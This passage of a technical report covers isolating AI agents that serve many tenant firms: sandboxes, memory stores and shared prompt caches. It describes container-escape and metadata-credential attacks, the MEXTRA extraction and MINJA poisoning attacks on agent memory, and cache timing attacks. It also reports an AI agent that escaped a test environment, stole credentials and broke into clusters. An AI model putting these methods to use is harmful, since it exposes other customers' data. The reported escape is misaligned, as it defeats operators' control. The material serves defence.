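| The host's process namespace | A view of other firms' programs, and sometimes their memory or passwords | A separate process namespace |
| The host's network namespace | Access to services meant only for the host itself | A separate network with chosen connections |
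| Cloud metadata service | The machine's own cloud credentials | Block the address from containers |

The cloud provider's metadata service is easy to miss because it isn't part of the container's configuration. A machine can use this service, at a fixed network address, to look up its settings and obtain temporary credentials. If the provider lets containers reach that address by default, firm A's agent can request the machine's credentials, which may give access to storage or other machines that hold firm B's data.

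In 2024, Wiz used this weakness at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing and running AI models. Its researchers uploaded a model file containing their own code, in a format that Hugging Face ran even when its scanner had marked the file as dangerous. The code ran in a container on shared machines and could reach the metadata service. Without needing a kernel flaw, the researchers used the machine's credentials to obtain secrets from the cluster (the group of machines that ran the containers) and could have reached other customers' models.

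The service that builds customers' applications had a second weakness. It stored the resulting images in a registry shared by several customers, and any customer's build could read or overwrite the others' images. An attacker could have replaced firm B's application with an altered copy without entering firm B's container.

Wiz recommended blocking containers from the metadata service and requiring a login for the registry. Hugging Face worked with Wiz to mitigate the problems and then adopted Wiz's product to look for configuration mistakes. Wiz therefore had a commercial interest in the case, but Hugging Face also published its own account.

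Two years later, an AI agent system exploited a similar weakness at Hugging Face. The company's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes a July intrusion that the system carried out from start to finish. It ran code through a malicious dataset, took control of a machine, collected credentials and entered several internal clusters over a weekend. Trinh and Nguyen (2023), who had already written about this kind of attack, added in an August 2026 update that the agent had escaped from an OpenAI test environment. They say it obtained credentials from the metadata service and used a privileged container to take over the machine. The incident shows that an AI agent can combine configuration mistakes like these without human guidance, but it is weak evidence about how well agents would perform against a hardened container.

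Hugging Face fixed the two flaws that had let the dataset run code, rebuilt the affected machines, replaced the stolen credentials and tightened its rules on which containers may start. When it disclosed the intrusion, it was still assessing whether the attack had affected customer data.

### When is a shared kernel acceptable?

If the 40 tenants are departments of one company instead of separate firms, their employees have little reason to attack each other, and the company can dismiss those who do. The main dangers are then accidents and injected text, and a hardened container handles many of both. To reach another department's files, an outsider would have to take over an agent and also have a working kernel exploit. Separate kernels would use more memory and take more work to run, and the company might do more good by spending the money on fixing overly broad database logins.

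The risk is higher if a tenant may be hostile. A malicious customer at firm A can rent a seat, ask the agent to run ordinary commands and wait for the next published exploit, which in 2026 would rarely have taken long. They don't have to fool the agent or hope that a takeover coincides with an unpatched flaw. One success would expose all 200,000 documents. Wiz argues that services with many customers should never rely on containers alone and should add at least one strong barrier, such as virtual machines. UT Austin's slides also recommend a virtual machine when a shared kernel is too great a risk.

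Copy Fail supports that advice. According to CERT/CC, the flaw also affected kernels inside virtual machines, but an attacker couldn't use it to break out of a virtual machine to the host or to another tenant. It would still have let firm A's agent take over firm A's virtual machine, where it could reach 5,000 documents.

Separate kernels can fail too. Januscape, the virtual machine escape in UW–Madison's list, affected KVM, the part of Linux that runs virtual machines. In October 2026, AlmaLinux's *PwnEscape (CVE-2026-99999)* (2026) described another escape, which Red Hat and the Linux kernel's security team rated critical. Anyone in control of a virtual machine could read the host's kernel memory, and the researcher who found the flaw also ran code as root on the host. But these escapes are a much smaller share of the 2026 record than flaws that a process in a container might use. An agent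 in an unprivileged container inside the virtual machine may also have to break out of the container first.

A separate kernel for each firm therefore seems the better default for customers who don't know each other. The host can run one virtual machine per firm and keep using containers inside it to separate that firm's employees and tasks. This takes 40 extra kernels, however many sessions are open. Separate agent groups in NanoClaw aren't enough, because their containers share the host's kernel by default.

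## What do stronger sandboxes add, and what do they cost?

A host that wants to keep firm A's agent off the shared kernel has two main options. It can run a userspace kernel, a program that handles most of the agent's system calls itself, or it can give the agent a microVM, a small virtual machine with its own kernel. Both make firm B's data harder to reach but use more memory or slow some work. How much they protect the data also depends on settings and updates.

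### How a system call travels

When firm A's agent runs a command that opens a file in an ordinary container, the system call goes straight to the shared kernel. A single exploitable flaw in that kernel can expose other firms' data.

gVisor, a userspace kernel from Google, intercepts the call first. *Isolation Failure From Shared Storage* (2026) describes its two main processes. The Sentry does the work of a Linux kernel for one container, and the Gofer fetches files from the host on the Sentry's behalf. An attacker normally has to take over the Sentry and then exploit the host's kernel using only the calls that the Sentry may still make.

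In a microVM, the call goes to a complete Linux kernel inside the virtual machine, called the guest kernel. The guest kernel reaches disks and networks through virtual devices provided by a virtual machine monitor, a program on the host such as Firecracker, Cloud Hypervisor or libkrun. An attacker who takes over the guest kernel controls only firm A's virtual machine. To get out, they need a flaw in the monitor or in the host kernel's KVM code. If they take over the monitor, a seccomp filter may still limit which system calls they can make.

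gVisor and Firecracker both predate today's agents. Young and colleagues measured gVisor in 2019 and found that simple system calls were at least 2.2 times slower than in ordinary containers, and that opening and closing some files was 216 times slower. Agache and colleagues described Firecracker in 2020, when Amazon was already using it to run customers' short programs. They reported start times under 125 milliseconds and less than 5 MB of extra memory per microVM. The memory figure excludes what the guest kernel and the customer's program use, which is most of the memory a host has to supply today.

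### Five products on one machine

In *AI Code Sandboxes*, Andronchik and Lokhmakov (2026) installed five sandbox products on the same server with their default settings. They ran 28 probes for host details that a sandbox should hide, such as the processor model. They also counted the system calls to the host that each product's seccomp filter allowed, and tested 14 kernel features that attackers have exploited.

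| Product | Engine | Host details leaked, of 28 | Host system calls permitted | Risky features reachable, of 14 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| E2B | Firecracker | 0 | 55 | 7 |
| Microsandbox | libkrun | 0 | No filter | 11 |
| Arrakis | Cloud Hypervisor | 1 | Filter on 32 of 33 threads, size unknown | 12 |
| gVisor | Userspace kernel | 2 | 84 | 5 |
| Daytona | Ordinary container (runc) | 10 | No filter | 11 |

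Daytona's ten leaks included the serial numbers of the host's disks, which can also show which sandboxes share a machine. gVisor revealed the host's total memory and its hardware model. Arrakis revealed the processor model, which an operator can hide by changing a setting.

All three microVM products scored worse than gVisor on the risky features, and Arrakis scored worse than the ordinary container. But a feature counts as reachable if any kernel handles the request, and in a microVM that is usually the guest kernel. Although Microsandbox and Daytona both scored 11, exploiting one of these features in Microsandbox would normally give an attacker control of one customer's virtual machine, while in Daytona the attack would be on the host's kernel.

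More seriously, Arrakis lets programs in the guest open `/dev/kvm`, the interface for creating virtual machines. Andronchik and Lokhmakov confirmed that it responded to three harmless requests, but did not try to create a virtual machine. An agent that summarises contracts does not need this interface, and access to it exposes more of the virtualisation code to attack.

Daytona's results are also worse than a well-configured container's would be, because it starts every container in privileged mode. NanoClaw removes those privileges, so the table is weak evidence about NanoClaw's containers.

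#### Old versions

In the two years to May 2026, researchers published flaws that could help an attacker escape a sandbox: four in runc, two in Firecracker, one in Cloud Hypervisor and none in gVisor. The developers of runc, Firecracker and Cloud Hypervisor released fixes on the day they announced the flaws. Some products did not include the fixes until much later.

Arrakis had used the same version of Cloud Hypervisor for at least 471 days, while Cloud Hypervisor's developers published 12 newer ones. Arrakis therefore still had a critical flaw at least 90 days after they fixed it. E2B's self-hosted software had used one Firecracker version for 399 days and lacked a fix that was at least 44 days old. Outsiders can't tell which version E2B's cloud service runs. Daytona's default installation included all the recent runc fixes. gVisor's users had received four fixes between 165 and 458 days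 before the flaws became public.

As of May, an operator who chose Arrakis for its virtual machines was running software with a published critical flaw, while a Daytona operator was running up-to-date software with a weaker design. Either product may have changed since. Checking the installed version takes minutes, and an operator may learn more from it than from knowing the type of engine.

libkrun had no published flaws at all, but it also had no public fuzzing, which means feeding a program large numbers of unusual inputs to make it fail. Its clean record may only mean that few people have looked. gVisor is the only one of the five engines with continuous fuzzing and public results.

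#### What the study implies for tenants

Andronchik and Lokhmakov assume that one operator runs untrusted code on its own machine. They exclude attacks between tenants, timing attacks, and attacks on the software that manages the sandboxes.

Part of the result still applies. Firm A's agent could reach firm B's data by escaping to the host, so a product that is easy to escape from is also a poor boundary between the two firms. But a product could stop every escape and still let firm A's agent reach firm B's data through a shared folder, a shared cache or an unprotected management service.

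### How much slower is the work?

Stronger sandboxes slow heavy calculation least, because a program that only calculates makes few system calls. In *Goldilocks Isolation* (2025), the company Edera compared gVisor with Kata Containers, software that runs each container in a lightweight virtual machine. On a processor test, both completed about 367 operations a second. gVisor started in 0.4 to 0.7 seconds and Kata in 1.9 seconds. Edera sells a competing product, but these results don't cover it.

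gVisor slows work with many files more, because a request may pass through both the Sentry and the Gofer. *Caging the Agents* (2026), which describes agents in a healthcare company, reports a 20% to 40% slowdown for reading files in sequence. Opening a network connection took 2 to 5 milliseconds longer. The model took 500 to 3,000 milliseconds to respond, so users of those agents would hardly notice either delay. An agent that compiles software or searches thousands of small files would lose more time.

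Ordinary containers can also slow software down. *Sandlock* (2026) reports that, on a small workstation, the Redis database handled about 76% as many requests in Docker as it did without a container.

Programs on a shared host can also slow each other down. *Locked In, Leaked Out* (2025) tested one program while adding up to seven others that used memory heavily. The program slowed down under runc and gVisor as the others were added, but not under Firecracker, because each guest kernel manages memory it obtained at startup. Firm A's agent could time its own memory requests to guess when firm B is busy, but it would have had much less to measure under Firecracker in this test.

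### How many fit on a machine?

*DeepSeek Elastic Compute (DSec)* (Huang, Tang et al., 2026) describes the service in which the AI company DeepSeek trains and tests its agents. One machine, with about 1.56 TB of memory, has run at least 3,200 containers or 800 microVMs without trouble. That is about 0.5 GB per container and 2 GB per microVM. The two types did different work, so the microVM's separate kernel doesn't account for the whole fourfold difference.

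These densities are possible because agents spend most of their time waiting. About 90% of DeepSeek's sandboxes used no more than 5% of the processor time they had requested. Yan, Wang and colleagues (2026) found in *Sandman* that sandboxes in another large service spent 74% to 91% of their time waiting for the model. A waiting sandbox needs almost no processor time but keeps its memory.

MicroVMs waste some of that memory. The host and the guest kernel can each keep a copy of the same file data, and a guest doesn't automatically return memory it has stopped using. *Tide* (Wu, Liao and Gu, 2026) had the agent's software signal the host when a tool had finished or the model was generating a response, so the host could reclaim memory. This reduced memory use over the run by 34% to 45%, but runs took 1% to 5% longer.

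Huang and colleagues let microVMs on one machine share a single cached copy of common system files, which cut peak memory use by 40.2%. This sharing slightly weakens the separation between microVMs. *Isolation Failure From Shared Storage* examines how a shared file cache can leak information between containers and between virtual machines, and notes that gVisor doesn't necessarily make private copies of the host's files either. DeepSeek's shared files are read-only system software and tools, so they don't contain customers' documents. At worst, an agent might learn which tools other agents on the machine had recently used. Sharing customers' folders in the same way would be much riskier.

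### Warm, fresh or restored

A host can keep a "warm" microVM running between tasks or start a new one each time. *Aquifer* (2026) explains that starting one is slow because the host must create new virtual processors, network interfaces and disks, and can't copy them from a running microVM as it would copy an ordinary process. Most services therefore restore a snapshot, a saved copy of a machine's memory and state.

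*Readie* (Sivaraman, Li and colleagues, 2026) measured how much time snapshots save in containers by timing how long a new sandbox took to load one of three common Python packages.

| Method | Time until the package was ready |
|---|---|
| Load the package from disk | 2.74 to 7.28 seconds |
| Load a precompiled version | 1.00 to 2.80 seconds |
| Restore a snapshot with the package already loaded | 0.29 to 0.42 seconds |

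When the host first had to download the software, a sandbox with all three packages took 17.4 seconds.

Larger snapshots take longer to restore. In tests by Sivaraman and colleagues, restoring one took about 0.32 + 0.0031 × *S* seconds, where *S* is its size in megabytes. A 100 MB snapshot takes about 0.6 seconds and a 1,000 MB one about 3.4. Their system keeps several small snapshots with different packages and chooses the one that gets each request started soonest. Every request gets its own copy, which the system destroys afterwards.

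A snapshot is safe to share among tenants only if the host takes it before any customer data, passwords or encryption keys enter the machine. Otherwise every copy starts with them in memory.

#### A cost example for 40 firms

Suppose each of the 40 firms gives its agent 20 tasks during a ten-hour working day. Each task lasts 15 minutes, close to the median lifetime of DeepSeek's microVMs. Each microVM holds 2 GB of memory and takes two seconds to start, which is roughly Kata's startup time.

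| Arrangement | Average memory in working hours | MicroVM-hours a day | Waiting per firm a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| One warm microVM per firm, day and night | 80 GB | 960 | None |
| A fresh microVM for every task | 40 GB | 200 | 40 seconds |
| Fresh for every task, with five blank ones ready in working hours | 50 GB | 250 | Almost none |

Fresh microVMs are cheaper here because the firms use their agents only half the time during the day and not at all at night. If each firm ran 40 tasks, an average of 40 fresh microVMs would be running during working hours, and the daytime saving would disappear.

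The averages also understate peak demand. If all 40 firms ask for their email summaries at nine o'clock, the host needs 80 GB of memory under either plan, unless it makes some firms wait. *TenonAgent* (2026) reports that, without a queue, starting all the agents' microVMs at once on hosts with 8 to 16 GB of memory succeeded in only 20% to 70% of attempts.

Both plans protect firm B, as long as no microVM passes from one firm to another. Fresh microVMs mostly help firm A, by removing programs an attacker left behind. *Tracekit Box* (Ghosh, 2026) describes a typical layout, with a read-only system disk and a separate workspace. Anything the agent writes outside the workspace stays in memory and disappears with the microVM, but instructions planted in the workspace survive.

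#### Cleaning up for reuse

Some services clean a used sandbox instead of destroying it. Sandman, which Amazon uses to train coding agents, can reuse the sandboxes used to grade the agents' work. Yan and colleagues found that resetting the project folder wasn't enough, because grading also changed installed packages, home directories and running processes. Sandman records these when it creates the sandbox, restores them after each use and deletes the sandbox if it can't restore them. It reuses a sandbox at most eight times.

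Even this procedure checks only the places the developers thought to record. That is acceptable for grading, where a mistake spoils a test result, but not for passing a sandbox from one firm to another.

A service can also fail to destroy sandboxes it no longer needs. In a stress test of Sandman, callers gave up while their sandboxes were still starting, and 5,904 of those sandboxes remained until the final clean-up. On a customer-facing service, a leftover sandbox wastes memory and may keep a customer's files long after the task ends. Sandman now finishes creating such a sandbox, then deletes it or keeps it for another request.

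### What operators run

#### Docker Sandboxes

According to Docker's *Isolation layers*, each local Docker Sandbox is a microVM with its own kernel, network and copy of Docker. The agent can become root inside it because Docker relies on the virtual machine for protection. Passwords for model services stay on the host, where a proxy adds them to outgoing requests.

The operator can let the agent work directly on the host's folder, on a private copy, or without a host folder. A private copy prevents changes to the original, but the agent can still read everything in the original folder, including any files that contain passwords.

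A few connections to the host remain. Some agents get a shared store of skills, so an operator with several tenants should check whether their sandboxes use the same one. If a directly mounted folder contains a hard link (a second name for a file stored elsewhere), the agent can read and change that file. When the user registers a tool server locally, it runs on the host, outside the microVM.

Docker (2026) announced in March that NanoClaw could run each agent in one of these sandboxes with only its workspace mounted.

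Strong isolation can make an agent less useful. *SideKernel* (2026) reports 23 tests of whether developers' usual tools work inside a microVM. Docker Sandboxes and the researchers' own product each passed 19, and Microsandbox passed 12. The researchers chose the tests, so the ranking deserves some caution. These failures matter for security because an operator may respond by mounting more folders or going back to ordinary containers.

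#### Cloud services and Kubernetes

Wu and colleagues describe microVMs as the usual choice on hosted agent platforms, including Amazon Bedrock AgentCore and E2B. Customers don't have to maintain the sandboxes but must accept the platform's limits. Yan's team first used AgentCore's code interpreter, which at the time offered one sandbox size and allowed 1,000 sessions at once by default. When many training tasks ended together, their requests to close sessions exceeded the limit and some tasks timed out.

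Yan and colleagues then built Sandman on Kubernetes, using ordinary runc containers. MicroVMs would have required physical servers or virtual machines that can run others inside them, and gVisor only partly supported the packet filter the team needed. Agents' code runs as root, without a seccomp filter, on a kernel shared with other workloads, and the team writes that they "do not claim protection against a malicious co-tenant". This risk is reasonable for Amazon's own training jobs, but a host serving 40 unrelated firms shouldn't copy the design.

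In an early version of Sandman, each sandbox ran a small service that accepted commands over the network without checking who sent them. In a test, an unrelated container on the cluster used it to run commands in other sandboxes. A microVM's separate kernel would not have prevented this, because the service would still have accepted the commands. Sandman now requires a different secret token for each sandbox.

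On Kubernetes, operators choose the software that starts and stops sandboxes separately from the runtime that isolates them. For example, the healthcare company in *Caging the Agents* runs its agents on Kubernetes with gVisor.

DeepSeek runs containers inside larger virtual machines, so an escape from a container doesn't immediately reach the physical host, and uses microVMs for security-sensitive work. Agents there have crashed kernels by accident. One did so by searching every file on the system, including the special files in `/proc`, which triggered a kernel bug. A crash like that stops every container in a shared virtual machine, but in a microVM it stops only that agent's work.

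### Encrypted storage and confidential computing

A host can encrypt each firm's storage with a different key. If someone attaches firm B's disk to firm A's microVM by mistake, firm A's agent finds only unreadable data, as long as it can't request firm B's key. When a firm leaves, deleting its key makes its old backups unreadable. Encryption doesn't protect firm B's files if an attacker takes over firm B's own agent, because that agent needs to read them.

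Confidential computing extends the protection to memory. The processor encrypts a virtual machine's memory so that the host can't read it, and signs a statement identifying the software the machine started. Firm B can check that statement before sending its data. Firm B's memory should be unreadable to an attacker who escapes from firm A's virtual machine to the host, and to the hosting company's staff. But a database tool that can read all 40 firms' contracts will still return them in readable form.

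The slowdown depends on the workload. *Policy-Compliant Cloud Storage Systems* (2026) reports disk writes at 95% to 99% of normal speed, 8% to 15% overhead from encrypting memory, and network transfers up to 60% slower. In *Shielded but Lightweight* (2026), a confidential container on ARM processors served 792 small web pages a second, compared with 820 for an ordinary container.

Memory is often the larger overhead. *Implement Kubernetes Pod-Level Remote Attestation for Confidential Workloads on dstack* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compares two ways of running pods, the small groups of containers that Kubernetes manages as units.

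| Arrangement | Extra memory per idle pod | Start time |
|---|---|---|
| One confidential virtual machine per pod | About 2,075 MB | 8.85 seconds |
| Many pods in one confidential virtual machine | About 2 MB | 6.25 seconds |

With one virtual machine per pod, a server with 64 GB of memory holds about 30 pods, so 40 firms would need two servers. Sharing a virtual machine between pods removes that limit, but the firms then share a kernel again. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that a successful attack could then reach more data. To compensate, they encrypt each pod's storage separately and say that one pod can't read another's, even with root access to the shared machine. That claim seems too strong while both pods are running, because the shared kernel has to decrypt each firm's files for its agent. An attacker who controls the kernel could presumably read them too.

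For the 40 firms, sharing would protect against the hosting company but remove the boundary between customers. It makes more sense within one firm, for example to separate departments while keeping the cloud provider out.

### A separate stack for every tenant?

The strictest arrangement gives each firm its own sandboxes, database, message broker and tool servers. A forgotten filter or reused connection then can't leak firm B's contract to firm A, because firm A's systems don't contain it. Large customers sometimes insist on this arrangement, and it makes the host's promise much easier to check.

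The main objection to separate stacks is maintenance, since 40 stacks mean 40 databases to update, back up and monitor. Arrakis fell more than a year behind because a single line pinned the version number. With 40 stacks to update by hand, some would almost certainly fall behind, and a neglected private stack may be less safe than a shared one that engineers patch on the day a fix appears. Separate stacks therefore make sense only if the host builds and updates them automatically from one template. The system that does this can reach every customer's stack, so it needs stronger protection than any of them.

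The memory that sandboxes use is a weaker objection. Forty warm microVMs of 2 GB each would take up about 5% of the memory on one of DeepSeek's machines. Keeping one warm for each of 4,000 small customers would fill about five such machines, mostly with idle agents, so the host would do better to start microVMs on demand.

A sensible compromise for the 40 firms is to give each one its own microVMs, storage key and database login, and to share the software that schedules tasks. The firms can also share a database server if the server itself enforces the filters. A customer whose data is valuable enough to attract a determined attack, such as a law firm handling mergers, can pay for a separate stack.

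## What can still leak when files, messages and processes are kept apart?

Suppose firm A's agent has its own microVM, folder and message queues, and its database login can read only firm A's rows. Customer data can still cross between firms through a long-term memory that all the agents share or the model service they all call. Both belong to *S*, the shared components in the formula for reachable data. Even if the agent can reach only firm A's data, it can still send that data to any destination its rules allow.

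### How one user's memory reaches another

Many agents keep a long-term memory of past requests and how they handled them. When a request *q* arrives, the agent compares it with the stored requests and copies the closest matches into the model's context as worked examples. *Unveiling Privacy Risks in LLM Agent Memory* (2025) describes the selection in roughly this form:

*E*(*q*) = {(*q*<sub>*i*</sub>, *s*<sub>*i*</sub>) : *f*(*q*, *q*<sub>*i*</sub>) is among the *k* highest}

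Here *q*<sub>*i*</sub> is an earlier request, *s*<sub>*i*</sub> is the agent's solution to it, *f* measures similarity, and *k* is the number of examples, often three to five.

The formula does not depend on who made the earlier request. If an employee of firm B once asked for "a letter ending the Harlow Freight contract before we announce the merger", and an employee of firm A later asks for a termination letter, firm B's request may be among the closest matches. A shared memory can expose more than a shared session because it can return a record from any of the agent's past conversations, not just one.

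Dong, Xu and colleagues (2025) write in *Memory Injection Attacks on LLM Agents via Query-Only Interaction* that developers commonly share memories because agents do better with more examples.

#### Extracting other users' requests

*Unveiling Privacy Risks in LLM Agent Memory* also introduced an attack called MEXTRA, which needs only an ordinary user's access. The researchers tested it on two existing agents running on GPT-4o. EHRAgent writes code to query hospital records, and RAP shops on a simulated website. Each agent's memory held 200 requests drawn from public datasets.

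The attacker asks the agent to output the examples it has just retrieved, in a form that suits the agent's normal work. The shopping agent can't print text, for instance, so the attacker tells it to type the examples into the site's search box. With 30 such prompts, the researchers extracted 50 of the 200 requests from the hospital agent and 26 from the shopping agent. When they left out the instruction about the output's form, the numbers fell to 36 and 6.

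A single prompt can expose only the *k* records that the agent retrieves for it, so the attacker has to vary the wording to extract more. Knowing how the agent measures similarity helps the attacker. Agents that compared spelling leaked more than 30% of their memory after 50 prompts, while those that compared meaning leaked more than 10%. More requests also leaked from larger memories. The hospital agent leaked 31 requests from a memory of 50 and 59 from a memory of 500.

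GPT-4o is an old model, and current models may well refuse such blunt requests more often. But the agent retrieves firm B's record before the model decides whether to refuse, so only a refusal protects the record. Neither agent kept users' memories apart, and the researchers suggest isolating memories by user and by session.

#### Planting false records

A user who can read a shared memory can usually write to it too, because the agent stores each new request. Dong and colleagues used this in an attack they call MINJA, in which the attacker alters the memory only by sending requests to the agent.

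In the hospital example, the attacker asks an ordinary question about patient A and adds a false remark that patient A's data is now under patient B. The agent treats the remark as true, answers with patient B's data and stores the exchange. The attacker then repeats the question, shortening the remark each time, and the agent keeps reasoning the same way because it retrieves its earlier answers as examples. Eventually the memory contains normal-looking questions about patient A with solutions that use patient B's records. A doctor who later asks about patient A may get patient B's prescriptions.

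Across three agents, 98.2% of the attack requests led the agent to produce the false reasoning that the attacker wanted stored in memory. On average, 76.8% of the victims' later requests then went wrong. Most tests used GPT-4 or GPT-4o. The attack sometimes became less effective when other people used the agent heavily. On one hospital dataset, success fell from 68.9% to 31.1% as the number of harmless requests rose from 25 to 100, but it stayed above 80% on the other hospital dataset and the shopping site.

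Filtering the requests worked poorly. A detector designed to spot these specific attacks caught 131 of 135 attack requests on one hospital dataset but none of the 135 on the shopping site. A more general detector caught 53 of the 135 shopping-site attacks, but it also flagged 34 of 50 harmless requests on the hospital dataset.

MINJA misdirects the victim's agent but doesn't by itself disclose anything. An attacker might use the same route to plant an instruction to copy firm B's results elsewhere, though Dong and colleagues didn't test this. They also point out that separate memories don't stop someone who hijacks a user's account. With separate memories, though, a hijacked account at firm A would give access only to firm A's memory.

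#### Contamination without an attacker

Harmless requests can cause errors too. Suppose an employee of firm A tells the agent to count notice periods in working days. The agent stores the exchange, later applies that rule to firm B's contract, and gets the date wrong.

Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *No Attacker Needed*, measured this with 34 such conventions, pairing each with up to three later tasks from another user and running every pair three times on GPT-4o. They tested the hospital agent on two datasets, MIMIC-III and eICU, and also tested an assistant for a simulated Slack workspace whose users share one conversation history. They also tried a remedy in which a model rewrites each exchange to remove personal conventions before the agent stores it.

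| Agent | Runs contaminated | Runs contaminated after rewriting |
|---|---|---|
| Slack assistant | 57% | 6% |
| Hospital agent, eICU data | 71% | 33% |
| Hospital agent, MIMIC-III data | 60% | 41% |

Rewriting worked well on conversation but not on the hospital agent's memory, which also contains program code. The model removed the sentence asking for rounded costs but left the rounding in the stored code, and the agent copied it. Without rewriting, 98% of the failures on the eICU data were wrong answers rather than missing ones, so the user had no warning.

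These rates don't measure how often contamination happens in practice, because Yang and colleagues chose conventions that would cause errors elsewhere and chose later tasks that the agent otherwise got right. Still, the users did nothing unusual, so no attack detector would have helped.

### One memory for each tenant

Giving each firm its own memory store prevents all three problems, because firm A's requests then can't retrieve, poison or contaminate firm B's records. A host can also keep one store and filter it by owner. *A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents* (2026) describes a study called MemLeak, which tested invented users and found that separate stores, an ownership filter, and an ownership check on retrieved records each stopped one user's entries from reaching another.

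Separate stores seem safer than a shared store with filters, because programmers forget the filters, as they do in databases. *Structured Belief State and the First Precision-Aware Benchmark for LLM Memory Retrieval* (2026) reports that the product AgentMemory failed a test of isolation between users. According to a later bug report, its shared search function did not filter by agent.

A memory service may also have several ways to reach the same record. The service in *Governed Shared Memory for Multi-Agent LLM Systems* returned other groups' records when given an identifier. Its search function applied the group filter only partially, and about 44% of searches from another group still found the record. The developers fixed the identifier lookup on 31 May 2026, and none of 36 repeated attempts then succeeded.

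Operators should check what their memory software uses to label a record. According to *memorywire* (Munirathinam, 2026), mem0 stores memories under a user's identifier, while Letta stores its archive under the agent's. If one Letta agent served all 40 firms, their memories would presumably share a label unless the operator added another. Cognee doesn't expose its record identifiers, so an outside program can't delete an individual memory. If each firm has a separate store, the host can at least delete that firm's whole store when it leaves.

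Isolation also stops agents from learning from each other's work. If firm A's agent works out how to read a badly scanned lease, firm B's agent has to work it out again, and a new customer's agent starts with no examples. The host can make up for some of this by writing general examples based on invented contracts and giving every agent a read-only copy. Collecting lessons automatically from customers' work is riskier. The rewriting in *No Attacker Needed* left a third or more of the hospital runs contaminated, and it was designed to remove conventions rather than secrets.

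### What response times reveal

Firm A's and firm B's agents may also share a model service, whether the host runs the model itself or rents it. Before a model starts its answer, it processes the whole prompt, computing intermediate results called keys and values for each token (a word or part of a word). These results depend only on that token and those before it, so if two prompts begin with the same text, the service can save the results for that text from one prompt and reuse them for the other. This prompt caching saves a lot of computation for agents, which send the same long instructions with every call.

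The reuse also makes the answer start sooner. In simplified form, the time to the first token is

*T* ≈ *g* + *w* + *c*(*n* − *h*)

where *g* is the network delay, *w* is the wait for a free processor, *c* is the processing time per token, *n* is the length of the prompt and *h* is the number of tokens at its start that the service has already processed. Addagada (2026), in *Governing the KV Cache*, measured this on a small open-weight model and found that a cached prompt took 22% as long as a new one.

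If all customers share a prompt cache, an attacker can guess how another customer's prompt begins, send that text, and time the response. A fast response suggests that someone else recently sent the same text. The attacker may not need to time the response, because some services report the number of cached tokens or charge less for them.

#### An audit of 17 providers

In *Auditing Prompt Caching in Language Model APIs*, Gu, Li and colleagues (2025) tested commercial services in September and October 2024. One account sent a prompt of 5,000 random letters. A second account then sent a prompt with the same first 95%, and the researchers compared its response times with those for entirely new prompts. They collected 250 timings for each type of prompt and counted a difference only if chance would produce it less than once in 100 million tests.

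Gu and colleagues detected caching at 8 of the 17 providers they tested, and at 7 of these the cache was shared between unrelated customers for at least one model. OpenAI was among the seven because it shared a cache between customers for a model that converts text into numbers for searching. Its chat model, like Anthropic's, shared a cache only within one customer's organisation, as both companies' documentation stated. After the researchers reported their findings, at least five providers made changes, such as ending sharing between organisations or correcting their documentation.

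The audit shows that an attacker could confirm a guessed prompt, which is much easier than reading an unknown one. Gu and colleagues tried to recover prompts one token at a time but failed. They couldn't reliably detect one additional cached token, and a single wrong token ruins every later guess. They also couldn't easily repeat a measurement, because sending a guess adds it to the cache. When prompts were short, they could tell cached prompts from new ones no better than chance.

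#### Recovering whole prompts

Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) recovered prompts under conditions that favoured the attacker, using an attack called PromptPeek. Their paper, *I Know What You Asked*, was presented at the NDSS security conference. PromptPeek targets SGLang, open-source software for running models, which moves a request forward in the queue if more of its opening is already in the cache. The attacker sends several candidates for the next token in the victim's prompt. The candidate that gets an early answer matches the prompt, and the attacker moves on to the next token.

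The researchers simulated users of a 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 model on one graphics processor.

| What the attacker already knew | What the attacker recovered | Average success |
|---|---|---|
| The prompt's template | The user's input, fully or partly | 99% |
| The user's input | The template | 98% |
| Nothing | The prompt | 95% |

With a known medical template, 60 requests were enough to recover a person's gender, age, weight and height.

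The two studies differ mainly in their setting. Gu and colleagues worked over the internet against services whose queues they couldn't see, while Wu and colleagues knew the scheduling rules and had far less interference. A host that runs its own model for 40 firms is closer to Wu's setting. Its customers probably also use the same contract templates, which leaves an attacker only a few blanks to guess.

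#### The customer behind the customer

Sun and Xiao (2026) write in *Isonomy* that providers now generally limit cache sharing to one account. For example, Google Cloud's *Prompt caching* states that the caches for Claude models are unique to one customer's project.

This may not protect firm B, because the host may call the model with a single account for all 40 firms. The provider would then treat them as one customer and let them share a cache. Sun and Xiao note that users of resellers are exposed in the same way. Fahey (2026), in *CacheProbe*, raises the same question about OpenRouter, a gateway that passes many customers' requests to model providers under shared credentials.

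A captured agent could do the probing, because it sends requests to the model without anyone reviewing them. If it has a shell and access to the model service, it may also be able to choose the whole prompt. The host can prevent this by opening a separate project or account for each firm, if the provider keeps their caches apart. If the host runs its own model, vLLM and SGLang let it restrict which requests may reuse each other's cached work. Addagada's design mixes a secret value for each customer into the label of every cached block, so that one customer's request can't match another's block.

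#### What separate caches cost

Estimates of how much separate caches reduce a service's capacity vary widely. In Sun and Xiao's tests, a fully loaded service with a separate cache for each account handled 94.5% as many requests as one with a fully shared cache. *Characterizing Contention-Induced Reliability Collapse in KV-Cache Timing Side Channels* (2026) cites a system called SafeKV, which isolates only sensitive text and handled up to 2.66 times as many requests as a fully divided cache. The difference probably depends on how much text customers have in common.

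For agents, the loss should be small. Suppose each of the 40 firms gives its agent 20 tasks a day and each task takes 30 calls to the model, for a total of 24,000 calls a day. Each call begins with the same instructions. Even if each firm's cached copy expires between tasks, only the first call of each task has to process them again, which is 800 calls, or about 3% of the total.

Some designs try to keep the benefit of a shared cache. Addagada adds the secret value only where the common text in a prompt ends, and estimates that this retains 93% of the benefit. The defence relies on someone correctly identifying where private text begins, and Addagada evaluated it only in simulation. *Mirage* (2026) objects to selective sharing in general, because any text marked sensitive must still be processed in full, even for harmless users.

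Sun and Xiao let customers share all cached text, but delay each answer until it would have been ready without another customer's text. Without protection, an attacker's advantage over guessing reached 0.98 on a scale from 0 to 1. With the delay, it was at most 0.07, and the service still handled up to 98.4% as many requests. The host still saves computation by reusing cached text, although users no longer get faster answers from it.

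This protects only the request that uses the cached text. In laboratory tests, attackers have also learned about a cached prompt from the speed of unrelated requests waiting behind it. Sun and Xiao looked for this effect on the Anthropic, OpenAI and Gemini services. They couldn't tell from the speed of their own requests whether a neighbouring request was very long or only 64 tokens, so the effect is probably too small to use there. A host with a few processors of its own can't assume that the effect is too small to use on its system.

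### Sending data to a permitted destination

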